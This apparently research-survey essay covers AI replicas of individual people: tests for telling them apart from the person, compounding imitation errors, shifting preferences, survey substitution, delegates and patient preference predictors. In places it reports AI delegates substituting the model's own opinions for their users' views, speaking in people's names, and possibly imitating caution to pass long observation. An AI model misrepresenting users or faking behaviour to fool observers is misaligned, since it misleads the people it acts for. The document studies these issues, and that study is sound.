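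Questions that draw on knowledge of the subject are more informative. One of Wellyanto and colleagues' judges recognised the subject when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The replica was given the same exchange and missed the reference. Another judge called his conversation partner incompetent and became suspicious when he got no reaction, because his friend would have objected. The prompt may partly explain this, since it instructed the model to stay on topic.

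Using friends as judges also helps, but only partly because they know the subject's opinions. Shi and colleagues found that the judges who texted most often with the subject were better at detecting the replica, and that even siblings and close friends struggled if they rarely texted. So friends also help by recognising the subject's style, which doesn't answer the objection.

The choice of questions may matter as much as the choice of judge. In Guo and colleagues' study, fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, while retrieving old messages helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. A test of small talk would therefore favour a replica that matches the subject's tone, even if it gets their views wrong. Scoring a replica against answers from the subject that it hasn't seen avoids this problem, but misses anything that shows up only in conversation.

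### What passing a test rules out

Passing shows only that these judges couldn't find a difference with the questions and time they had. An average result can also hide a difference that one judge detects reliably. If nine colleagues can only guess but the subject's wife is always right, the average advantage is 0.1. Brunet therefore distinguishes how a replica does against typical judges from how it does against the best judge in a group. Passing with every possible judge would be a much stronger result, although in principle a vast table of stored replies could do that too.

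Brunet's conjecture that long observation would expose a replica applies to replicas whose operators can save, copy and reset them, and it rests on four assumptions. The first is that the replica has information about whether its operator can reset it, and that this information affects its behaviour. The second is that events have lasting consequences for goals, resources or commitments that the replica takes into account. The third is that judges look over a long period for signs that something is at stake, such as caution or reluctance to break a promise. The fourth is that nobody can fake those signs easily and consistently. Under these assumptions, a replica whose mistakes somebody else can undo should gradually stop behaving like a person who has to live with their own mistakes.

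Brunet first presented this conjecture as a theorem but withdrew that claim, partly because an unused backup can't change the behaviour of a replica that doesn't know about it. The last assumption looks weakest, because language models have learned from a huge amount of writing by people with something to lose and may be able to imitate caution for as long as anyone watches. Brunet accepts that the conjecture is false if they can.

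Brunet proposes an experiment that separately varies whether a replica believes its operator can reset it and whether the operator really does. If the conjecture is right, the replica's caution should depend on this belief. The judges would also need to know how much the subject changes over the same months, or they might reject a replica for differences the real person would show too.

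## How replicas behave in situations the record does not cover

The Circle employees who consult the Allaire skill bring it new proposals, some unlike anything in Allaire's interviews and messages. Such a difference between the situations in the record and those in which people use the replica is called distribution shift. The cloning loss puts no limit on errors in situations missing from the record. A replica's own earlier mistakes can also lead it into unfamiliar situations, even if nobody asks it an unusual question.

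### Errors that build up

In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the situation for the next one. Suppose a replica has a 1% chance per message of writing something its subject would never have written. The chance of at least one such message in 100 is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Even if a replica writes only one odd message in 100, that message makes the next one more likely to be wrong as well. The conversation now contains something the subject never wrote, along with the other person's reaction to it, and the record has no example of the subject in that position.

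Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of a mistake per step in the situations the demonstrator meets, and $T$ the number of steps. There are $T$ opportunities for a first mistake, and each could spoil up to $T$ steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

$$T^2\epsilon$$

If a replica has a 1% chance of going wrong at each message and never recovers, it will send on average about 0.5 wrong messages in a conversation of 10 messages and 37 in a conversation of 100. If it recovered immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that errors do grow quadratically with length in some tasks, so nobody can improve the quadratic bound without further assumptions.

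In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) cloned an expert that steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. The clone reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a maze that takes about 300 steps and 71.2% in one that takes about 700. In the larger maze, it followed the expert's path at first, then drifted off course and couldn't get back. On a task of more than 1,000 steps, the figure was 30.8%, though that task also used a humanoid robot, which may be harder to control.

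Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, is to ask the demonstrator for help where the clone goes wrong. The clone acts, the demonstrator says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the builder adds these situations and answers to the record and retrains the clone. After enough rounds, the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to $T$ if the demonstrator could recover from a mistake within a few steps. Turchin did an informal version of this when he corrected his sideload by hand.

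Dylan Foster and colleagues later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that ordinary cloning can often avoid quadratic growth without any such help. Ross and Bagnell hold $\epsilon$ fixed while the task gets longer, but longer demonstrations also contain more steps to learn from. Suppose a record has $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, and the error rate falls in proportion to the total number of steps, so that $\epsilon = c/(nT)$ for some constant $c$. Then

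$$T^2\epsilon = \frac{cT}{n}$$

and mistakes take up a constant share of the task, however long it is. Foster and colleagues' proof works with the probabilities of whole runs rather than single steps. It requires the logarithmic loss, a policy that the network can represent, and a network whose complexity doesn't grow with the length of the task. In experiments in two environments, they found that longer tasks made the clone's shortfall no worse.

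This is reassuring for a replica trained on long conversations and used in similar ones. It's much less reassuring for a replica built from survey answers and then used as a chat partner, because its record contains no long runs. The guarantee also assumes that the network is given what the subject saw.

Some evidence suggests that replicas of speakers can hold up well over time. *Point of Order* (2025), a study of simulated civic meetings, used a program that attributes speech to speakers to compare early and late turns. Fine-tuning reduced the average change between them from 0.128 to 0.080, and the fine-tuned replicas often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on. This is probably because their training examples all included earlier dialogue, so they were less prepared for the start of a meeting, when there was no earlier dialogue. But a replica can also become easier to recognise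 by turning into a caricature of the speaker.

For prompted models, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that reinserting the full description of the person during the conversation reduced drift. It also warns that "stability is not validity", since the same technique will preserve an inaccurate description just as well.

### Inputs that the record leaves out

Suppose someone gets a lunch invitation every weekday and accepts unless they have a one o'clock meeting. The record contains the invitations and replies but not the calendar. The meeting took place every Tuesday during the recorded period, so a replica trained on the record learns to refuse on Tuesdays.

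This replica is right every time, including on invitations the builder held back from the same months for testing. Then the company moves the meeting to Thursday. The replica keeps refusing Tuesday invitations, which the subject would now accept, and accepts Thursday invitations, which the subject would now refuse, so its accuracy drops to 60%. A cruder replica that accepted every invitation would have been right 80% of the time before and after the change.

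Tuesday was a stand-in cue, meaning that it predicted the subject's replies without influencing them. More invitations from those months wouldn't have helped, because "refuse on Tuesdays" and "refuse when there's a meeting" fit all of them equally well. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a related result for cases where the hidden context doesn't affect how the situation unfolds. In these cases, the demonstrations are useless for imitation unless the learner knows how that context was distributed in them or what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

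In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) point out that cloning normally assumes the record includes everything the demonstrator acted on. They give a criterion for determining, from a diagram of what influences what, whether imitation is still feasible when the record is incomplete. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears other cars' horns, while the dataset contains only images.

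Such omissions can do a lot of damage. Tagor and colleagues' maze has a hidden wind, and the learner has a compass that the wind disturbs. In training, an eastward gust both turns the needle east and makes the expert steer right, so the clone learns to steer right when the needle points east. When the wind changes, it steers into walls. Methods that used every available sensor had a success rate near zero, while the best methods that ignored the compass reached about 90% of the expert's. But these researchers had built the maze and knew which sensor to ignore. Nobody has a comparable diagram for a person's emails, where the missing inputs might include a phone call, a bad night's sleep or a grudge. (Some people have proposed adding biometric data to the record partly for this reason.)

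A replica can also learn the wrong cue even when the right one is in the record. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can fit the recorded driving well by braking when the light is on, but on the road the light won't come on until the network brakes. If the dashboard is covered in the training images, the network has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian in front of the car.

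The driver's previous actions can mislead a network in the same way. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game, in which one network saw the car's recent path and another didn't:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

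The first network predicted held-out human driving better but drove worse. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing, so copying the last action predicts their behaviour well until the car has to stop. A replica of a person could plausibly make the same mistake in conversation. If the subject's curt messages tend to come in runs because of moods that the record doesn't show, the replica may learn that one curt message follows another, and then stay curt after writing one by chance.

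The problem remains unsolved in robotics. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several recent cases, including robots that respond to the camera angle instead of their instructions. Each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. The only general remedy in the paper is to keep consulting the demonstrator, which takes a lot of human labour.

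A replica can sometimes infer a hidden input from the history. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) shows that this can work if the demonstrator knew the hidden input, because their earlier behaviour then carries information about it. For example, if the subject complained in the morning about a meeting that afternoon, the replica could use that message to predict the reply about lunch.

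It becomes risky, though, when the replica wrote the earlier messages itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices doesn't know, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. In the training data, whoever opened box 1 found the prize there, so the model now predicts a prize with certainty:

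$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{expert opens 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{model opens 1}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The model has used the first formula where it should have used the second. Similarly, suppose Allaire calls a partner's accounts sound only after he has read them. Asked about a partner whose accounts it hasn't seen, a bot might write that they are sound, because that is his usual answer. Once that sentence is in the conversation, the bot may give advice as if it had read them. The problem disappears if an employee pastes in the accounts, since the bot then has the information Allaire would have acted on.

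### When the subject changes

People keep having new experiences after the record ends, and these can change how they behave. For example, a replica built from someone's 2007 answers about financial risk could have described them accurately at the time but no longer done so by 2009, after the financial crisis.

A builder can keep adding new material to the record, but the old views remain in it, and a retrieval program may find those. Many tests of whether language models can follow a user's preferences miss this problem because the preferences never change. *HorizonBench* (2026) generates six-month histories of simulated users whose preferences change in response to events, and records the cause of each change.

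Telling a replica the date or what was happening at the time doesn't seem to improve its predictions. Zhang and Ma used repeated surveys of the same people during the COVID-19 pandemic, and varied whether the prompt included the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events. Gemma 4's accuracy stayed between 78.4% and 78.8%, and two other models varied just as little, even though the models usually recognised the dates and events. The evidence would be stronger if it came from questions on which people had changed their minds a lot, because the date shouldn't matter where opinions are stable.

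For the same reason, a replica can predict a person's later answers well without predicting change. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) builds replicas from people's earlier answers in a Dutch panel and tests them on later answers. The panel's core questions cover fairly stable matters such as personality and religion, so a replica that repeated the old answers might do well.

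*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) tests whether replicas can predict how their subjects' views will change. It surveyed 1,034 Americans three times about the economy and built replicas from the first survey only. It then compared the replicas' predictions with three alternatives: that nobody changes, that everybody moves towards the average, and that each participant answers like the replica of someone else who started with similar views. A replica has to predict better than all three before we can conclude that it captures how its own subject will change.

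### HugAgent

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether replicas can predict people's answers when conditions change. They recruited more than 120 people and kept 54 after quality checks. The participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they supported policies on health care, surveillance cameras or zoning, and also rated how much various reasons mattered to them. They then answered again under changed conditions, such as the authorities keeping surveillance footage for only two days and checking it only after a problem. A chatbot also interviewed them about their reasoning, in 8 to 20 questions and answers.

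The resulting test has 1,742 items. On 356 of them, a model had to infer what a person currently believed, such as whether more reliable technology would make them more favourable to cameras. On the other 1,386, it had to predict the person's ratings under a changed condition.

| | Current beliefs | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
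| Best model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Participants, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Best model's score above the most common answer | 62% | 38% |

The first four rows aren't directly comparable across columns, because a prediction under changed conditions counted as correct if it was within one point on the 5-point scale or two points on the 10-point scale. The last row, calculated like the earlier scores above baseline, gives a fairer comparison, and it shows that the models did clearly worse under changed conditions. The consistency figures are rough because they come from only 13 people. The best model under changed conditions was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is no longer a leading model, so today's replicas may do better.

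Li and colleagues then varied the information they gave GPT-4o about each participant. With demographics alone, it correctly predicted participants' responses under changed conditions 39.8% of the time. Adding the person's own interview and survey answers raised this to 63.1%. With somebody else's interview on the same topic, accuracy was 39.3%, so the benefit came from information about the individual. With the same person's interview on a different topic, accuracy was only 44.6%, so little of the benefit carried over from one topic, such as cameras, to another, such as zoning.

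Longer interviews didn't reliably make the replicas more accurate. Going from five questions and answers to the full interview raised accuracy on current beliefs by 5.2 points, although the uncertainty was large. Accuracy under changed conditions stayed within one point of its starting value. The full interview was the single best length for only 2 of the 54 participants on each topic. Moving or removing the most informative answers did more harm than replacing later, less informative ones with unrelated text.

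The models' main difficulty was telling whether someone would change their mind at all. On health care, GPT-4o got this right 49.4% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, and tended to predict no change. When it detected a change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time. Huxiu's *麻省理工：靠访谈让AI模拟真人，这条路能走多远？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, suggests this is because an interview shows which considerations matter to someone and in which direction they push, but not how much it would take to change that person's mind. Someone who says they worry about the cost of public health care may not know whether saving $3,000 a year would be enough to change their view.

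### Testing a replica by changing the situation

The lunch replica passed every test on held-out invitations because those invitations came from the same months as the record, when the meeting was always on a Tuesday. The tests therefore could not show whether the replica was responding to the day or to the meeting. A builder could have found the error by asking the subject whether they would accept a lunch invitation on a Tuesday without a meeting.

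Cipresso (2026), in *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations*, makes such deliberate changes the basis of validation. The idea comes from system identification, the branch of engineering in which people learn how a machine responds by feeding it inputs they have chosen. The researcher exposes the subject to one set of changes, or perturbations, and fits a model to the responses. The subject and the model then both face a second set, which played no part in the fitting. The model passes if

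$$\sup_{u \in U_{\text{test}}} D\big(P_S(\cdot \mid u),\, P_R(\cdot \mid u)\big) \le \delta$$

Here $u$ is a sequence of changes from the second set, $P_S$ and $P_R$ are the distributions of the subject's and the replica's behaviour over time under those changes, $D$ measures the distance between them, and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

This is more demanding than a test on held-out questions of the same kind. A replica that relies on a stand-in cue can do as well on those questions as on the record, but a well-chosen change separates the cue from what the subject was responding to. The formula also takes the worst case ("sup"), so good results under other changes can't make up for a failure under one. Because it compares whole sequences of behaviour, it can also detect a replica that starts well and then drifts.

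The value of the test depends on which changes the builder chooses. Cipresso calls a set of changes informative if any two different models would behave differently under at least one of them. Ordinary Tuesday invitations can't separate the two lunch rules, however many the builder tries. To choose efficiently, De Haan and colleagues train a network to act on many different subsets of the inputs, find the situations in which the resulting policies disagree most, and ask the demonstrator only about those. This resolved the confusion with far fewer questions than DAgger needed.

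It can be difficult to change only one fact about a person when prompting a language model. Zhang and Ma note that a prompt that gives the person's age as 65 may also lead the model to infer retirement, poorer health and a lower income. If the replica's answer changes, any of these could be the cause. The researcher therefore can't treat that answer as a finding about the subject, and needs the subject's own response to the same change.

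HugAgent is a partial version of such a test, since it changes one condition and compares the model's prediction with the person's answer. But its participants only read about the change and reported what they would think. Cipresso proposes putting people in virtual reality instead, where a researcher could, for example, switch the rules of a task without warning and record their choices and reaction times. The paper doesn't report results for a replica of a real person. The method also needs subjects who stay much the same from one trial to the next, and passing would show only that the replica works for the range of changes and the length of time tested.

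Some situations are also impossible to stage. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a human driver, whom nobody should put in danger just to see how they react. A builder can't stage a bereavement or a bankruptcy either. If the subject has never been through one, the builder can only ask them what they think they would do.

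## What a replica must get right to stand in for a person

How much a replica's errors matter depends on how it is used. A researcher who wants the average answer to a question can tolerate errors that would be disastrous in a replica used to approve payments or to predict whether a patient would want resuscitation.

### Surveys and experiments with fewer people

A researcher who asks only replicas can't tell how far their average is from the real one. A safer method, called prediction-powered inference, is to ask a smaller number of people and use replicas to make the estimate more precise. The researcher needs replicas of the $n$ people who answer and of $N$ others whom nobody asks. The estimate of the population's average answer is

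$$\hat\theta = \lambda \bar R_N + (\bar H_n - \lambda \bar R_n)$$

where $\bar H_n$ is the average answer of the people asked, $\bar R_n$ is the average of their replicas, $\bar R_N$ is the average of the other replicas, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

Suppose the people asked give an average answer of 64, their replicas 72 and the other replicas 70. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $70 + 64 - 72 = 62$. The replicas' tendency to answer too high cancels out because it affects both groups of replicas equally. The estimate is 2 points below the people's average because their replicas gave higher answers than the others, which suggests that the sample happened to include unusually enthusiastic people.

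That inference only works if enthusiastic people have enthusiastic replicas. If the replicas don't track differences between individuals, the 2 points are just noise and the best weight is zero. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{1 + n/N}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of people's answers and $r$ is the correlation between people's answers and their replicas'. With unlimited replicas, $n/N$ goes to zero, so a study that would have needed $n_0$ people now needs

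$$n = n_0(1 - r^2)$$

A study that would otherwise need 1,000 people needs about 960 at $r = 0.2$ and about 510 at $r = 0.7$. The average correlation of 0.197 in Peng and colleagues' studies would save about 4% of the sample, and the 0.590 in *Synthetic Personalities* would save about 35%.

So how well each replica matches its person matters here, even though the researcher only wants an average. A company could use replicas that match poorly if it already knew their average was right, but it would have to ask people to find that out.

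Wang and colleagues test whether replicas can stand in for people using a criterion they call statistical substitutability. Replicas pass for a particular quantity if a study that combines them with fewer people gives valid results and is at least as precise as the full human study. When the quantity is the effect of an experiment, replicas have to predict whose answers will be unusually high or low compared with others in the same condition.

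In the 12 experimental comparisons tested in Twin-2K-500, the median correlation within conditions was 0.028, and 10 of the 12 correlations were below 0.10. In an experiment on framing, the replicas appeared to reproduce the effect reasonably well (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 in people), but the correlation was 0.003. The highest correlation, 0.260, came from an experiment in which the replicas' effect went in the wrong direction.

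Wang and colleagues also asked whether replicas could make up the shortfall in a study that had recruited only 90% of its intended sample. This requires $r^2 > 0.1$, or a correlation above 0.316, which none of the 12 comparisons reached. The replicas failed in all 500 simulations run for each comparison at the original sample sizes.

The Twin-2K-500 replicas ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and much of each person's record had little to do with the experiments. Wang and colleagues therefore tried six models on a more favourable task, with records that included each person's party. The models predicted how negatively Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. The best average correlation was still only 0.222, from GPT-5.4, and the largest reduction in variance was 6.9%, using a weight calculated from the full human sample. When the researchers estimated the weight from fewer people, as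 they would have to in practice, adding the model's predictions often made the results less precise.

Running more models has limited value too. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses a simulation's accuracy as an equivalent number of human respondents, and finds that shared errors cap the gain from combining models. But the newest models became considerably more useful when given real answers from the same survey. A researcher with a limited budget may therefore do better to survey a few people than to add simulations.

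### Answering and acting for someone

When a replica answers colleagues or acts for its subject, someone may rely on each answer, whereas in a survey nobody acts on any one replica's answer.

A replica that stands in for a person must judge as that person would, not just competently. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, gives the example of a manager who wants to know how a particular analyst would weigh new evidence. Two good analysts can reach different conclusions from the same records, so a sound recommendation could still misrepresent the analyst. *Work Agents* recommends testing the replica on decisions the person made from comparable information, and comparing it with an ordinary assistant given only the person's preferences.

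A replica standing in for a person must also judge when to speak. *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) replaced one participant in each of 137 recorded design meetings with a language model. The model learned about the participant from the first part of the meeting and was tested on the rest. A prompted model stayed silent at 51.4% of the points where the participant had contributed an idea, and recovered 26.1% of the ideas. A system that kept track of open questions and people's positions stayed silent at 2.5% of these points and recovered 52.2% of the ideas.

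This is a big improvement, but it implies that the delegate also spoke roughly twice as often without being credited with the participant's idea, on about 45% of occasions, up from 22%. Only 0.6% of its contributions were invented, so most of these uncredited ones were probably harmless in a design meeting. They might do more harm in a negotiation, where saying the wrong thing in somebody's name can be worse than saying nothing. The recorded meeting also continued unchanged, so nobody reacted to what the delegate said.

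Average accuracy counts every error equally, even though some cost far more than others. Suppose one bot gets 50 in 1,000 messages wrong, and each error costs $20 to fix. Another gets 10 in 1,000 wrong, but in one of them it tells a supplier that a contract is approved when it isn't, and that mistake costs $50,000. The second bot is more accurate, but its errors cost about 50 times as much in total.

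Such errors are also hard to find in testing. If a serious error occurs once in 1,000 messages, a test on 200 messages has an 82% chance of missing it. The builder would need about 3,000 messages without a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and those messages would have to resemble the ones the bot will get in use.

A convincing imitation can make an error worse, because colleagues have less reason to question a message that sounds like the person. *Cognitive Digital Twins* points out that recipients may not know whether the person or the replica wrote a message. The replica may also act within its general permissions but do something the person wouldn't have endorsed in that situation, while others take its tone and decision as the person's own. *From Role to Person* (2026) concludes that a stand-in for an absent colleague should never impersonate that person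 or commit to actions on their behalf. A bot that only helps employees prepare for a conversation with their chief executive, as Allaire's does, fits that rule much more easily than one that approves the partnership.

If a replica does act, letting the subject correct it limits how long an error lasts and shows the builder where the replica goes wrong. But people may not correct it even when they can. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents interview their users and then join political discussions for them, often ones the users don't know about. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them an action that might misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 had ever revised one.

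There are reasons to doubt that the other 83 were satisfied. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough, since only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests the agents were partly giving the model's opinions instead of their users'.

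When a user corrected a mistake, the edit also usually updated the agent's memory, which affected later discussions, but the same mistake remained in earlier ones until the user found it. Low and colleagues note that the burden of finding these mistakes grows as the agent does more. Checking everything a delegate does would use up much of the time it was meant to save, so it seems sensible to require approval in advance for the few actions that could be damaging or hard to reverse.

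### Deciding for someone who can no longer be asked

Some people can't correct a replica's mistakes. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make key medical decisions when they come up. A relative usually then decides as the patient's surrogate. In many countries the surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment.

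Relatives find it difficult to predict which treatments a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report on 16 studies in which 2,595 surrogates predicted a patient's answers about hypothetical treatments and were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a similar median of 71%, though it includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were more accurate.

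Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a simple rule based on what most Americans say they want. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On a set of relatively easy scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. Surrogates who had known the patient for years were not measurably more accurate than a rule that took no account of who the patient was.

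Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor that would use characteristics such as age and religion. Critics objected that it would treat patients as members of a group. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responded by proposing the P4, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records or answers to questions about treatment.

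Proponents of a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) argue that it could be more accurate than relatives and might reduce the distress of those who feel solely responsible for a treatment decision. They also argue that it would give some voice to patients who have nobody to speak for them. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, their 2026 reply to critics, says that a P4 should support human surrogates, not replace them.

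Nobody has yet fully tested a P4, but researchers have tested two related systems. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and Jox, who had earlier criticised the P4, worked with colleagues to predict from survey data whether each of 1,811 Swiss people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their models were up to 70.6% accurate and did better than the participants' partners. How impressive that accuracy is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation.

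In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained a GPT-4o agent to make resuscitation decisions for them. They stated their values, then made their own choice in each of five scenarios before seeing the agent's. They said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but in 9 of those they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the agent's reasons. The agent therefore matched their original choices in 56 cases (75%). Predicting the group's more common choice in each scenario would have matched 53.

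Earp and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because of Park and colleagues' replicas. They suggest that a P4 with about 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives. However, the 85% is a normalised accuracy, whereas the relatives' 68% is not. Before normalisation, replicas built from interviews match about 69% of their subjects' survey answers, and those answers aren't about resuscitation. There is little evidence so far that a personal record predicts such decisions much better than relatives or simple statistics do.

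Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a P4 would be useless even if it worked, because family and doctors should read anything relevant the patient has written, with its date and context. If the patient has written nothing relevant, the model relies on what people in general want and presents this in the patient's voice. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would show the patient's own statements instead.

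This is a good argument for showing the evidence, but it leaves out records that give some basis for inferring an answer they don't state, as Park and colleagues' interviews did. A patient might never mention ventilators but write often about dreading dependence. Marchegiani could correctly reply that such an inference still relies on how other people's attitudes go together, but relatives presumably reason in a similar way.

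A P4 is also hard to test, because an incapacitated patient can't say whether its prediction was right. Researchers can test it on people who can still decide, as they do with relatives' predictions, but those people's preferences may change later. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, which limits relatives' predictions as well.

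It also isn't obvious that a P4 should be a faithful replica. Suppose a patient always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles. A good behavioural replica would refuse them too. Earp and colleagues think doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous drugs for this reason, because the P4 should identify treatments that fit the patient's deeper values rather than reproduce every choice the patient would have made. But a record of refusals doesn't show which ones came from values and which from fear. Someone has to judge that, however accurately the P4 predicts past choices.

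### Predicting a choice and making it

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment contains two claims, one about what the patient would have decided and another that people ought to act on that decision. A predictor can only provide evidence for the first claim.

Even if a replica always predicts correctly how its subject would vote, its prediction isn't a vote, and officials have no right to count it if the subject stays at home. Voting creates a vote to be counted, whereas a prediction only describes what the person would do. Consent is similar, because it gives a doctor a permission the doctor didn't have before.

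Funer and Hempeler apply this to advance directives, documents in which people set out their wishes for treatment in case they lose capacity. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". By signing one, a patient exercises the right to decide and also gives evidence of what they want. Surrogates should therefore follow expressed wishes first, then presumed wishes, and turn to the patient's best interests only if nobody knows enough to presume any. A P4's prediction counts as a presumed wish, however accurate it is.

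Funer and Hempeler accept that a predictor may help when a patient has left no instructions and there is therefore no decision for it to override. They worry that enthusiasm for prediction will draw effort away from helping people state their wishes. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of promoting advance directives have had limited success and that many patients will still arrive without one.

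People can also give a predictor some authority in advance. Earp and colleagues want them to decide, while they still can, which of their data a P4 may use. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest people could state in their directives whether they prefer a surrogate or a statistical predictor. If somebody has chosen the predictor, doctors have a reason to follow it besides its accuracy, just as they have a reason to listen to a relative the patient appointed even if a stranger would guess better.

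Without such a choice, relatives may not accept that the more accurate predictor should prevail. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five wouldn't have used one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen.

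Another option is to use the replica while the person can still answer. A P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and sign. The signature would make the contents the person's own decision, even where they had to correct a wrong prediction. But the draft could also influence the preferences it was meant to predict. This seems to have happened in the nine cases where Sim and colleagues' participants adopted the agent's view. They may have thought the question through more carefully, or deferred to a confident explanation. A builder could reduce the risk of deference by asking people for their own answer first, as Sim and colleagues did, and by asking again some weeks later without showing them the draft.

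## Why the same behaviour can come from different inner workings

A record of refused injections fits a patient who fears needles as well as one who objects on principle, and so does a replica trained on it. The general argument has two premises:

1. Builders select a replica only for its outputs.
2. Many different mechanisms produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

If different inner workings can produce the same behaviour, then matching a person's behaviour doesn't show that a replica works the same way, though it might. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible accounts equally well.

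The first premise is true of behavioural cloning, since two networks that assign the same probabilities to the subject's actions have the same loss, whatever goes on inside them. It's also true when a builder corrects a replica by hand, since the builder judges the replies and not the computation behind them. The second premise needs a proof, but the proof requires only very small machines.

### A switch and a counter

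Suppose a customer alternates between tea and coffee on each visit to a café, starting with tea. One machine that does this is a switch with two states, "tea next" and "coffee next", which flips after every order. Another is a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one after each visit, and returns to 0 after 3. It orders tea at 0 and 2, and coffee at 1 and 3.

After $n$ visits, the switch is at "tea next" exactly when $n$ is even. The counter shows the remainder of $n$ divided by 4, which is also even exactly when $n$ is even. The two machines therefore always place the same order, and we can't tell them apart by their orders, however many visits we observe. They still differ inside, because the counter is in different states on the first and third visits, while the switch is in the same state on both.

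This proof covers only one kind of input, a visit. If every fourth drink were free and somebody asked when the next free one was due, only the counter would have the information needed to answer. A wider range of questions can therefore distinguish more mechanisms. But a counter that runs from 0 to 7 could match the four-state counter on both orders and free drinks, so these questions couldn't tell the two counters apart.

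### What complete behaviour would settle

Automata theory, the mathematics of such machines, describes exactly what a machine's behaviour does not determine about its inner workings. The main results go back to Edward Moore's 1956 work and a theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode from the same decade. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott treat the machines as "black boxes" that react deterministically and have finitely many internal states.

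Imagine an observer who knows a machine's output after every possible sequence of inputs. Call two histories $u$ and $v$ equivalent if no later inputs $w$ would ever reveal a difference between them:

$$u \sim v \iff \text{output}(uw) = \text{output}(vw) \ \text{ for every } w$$

If two histories leave a machine in the same state, it will respond identically from then on, so the histories are equivalent. Histories that aren't equivalent must therefore leave it in different states, so the machine needs at least one state for each group of equivalent histories. A machine with exactly that many states exists, because the groups themselves can serve as its states. Any other machine of that size with the same behaviour differs only in the names of its states.

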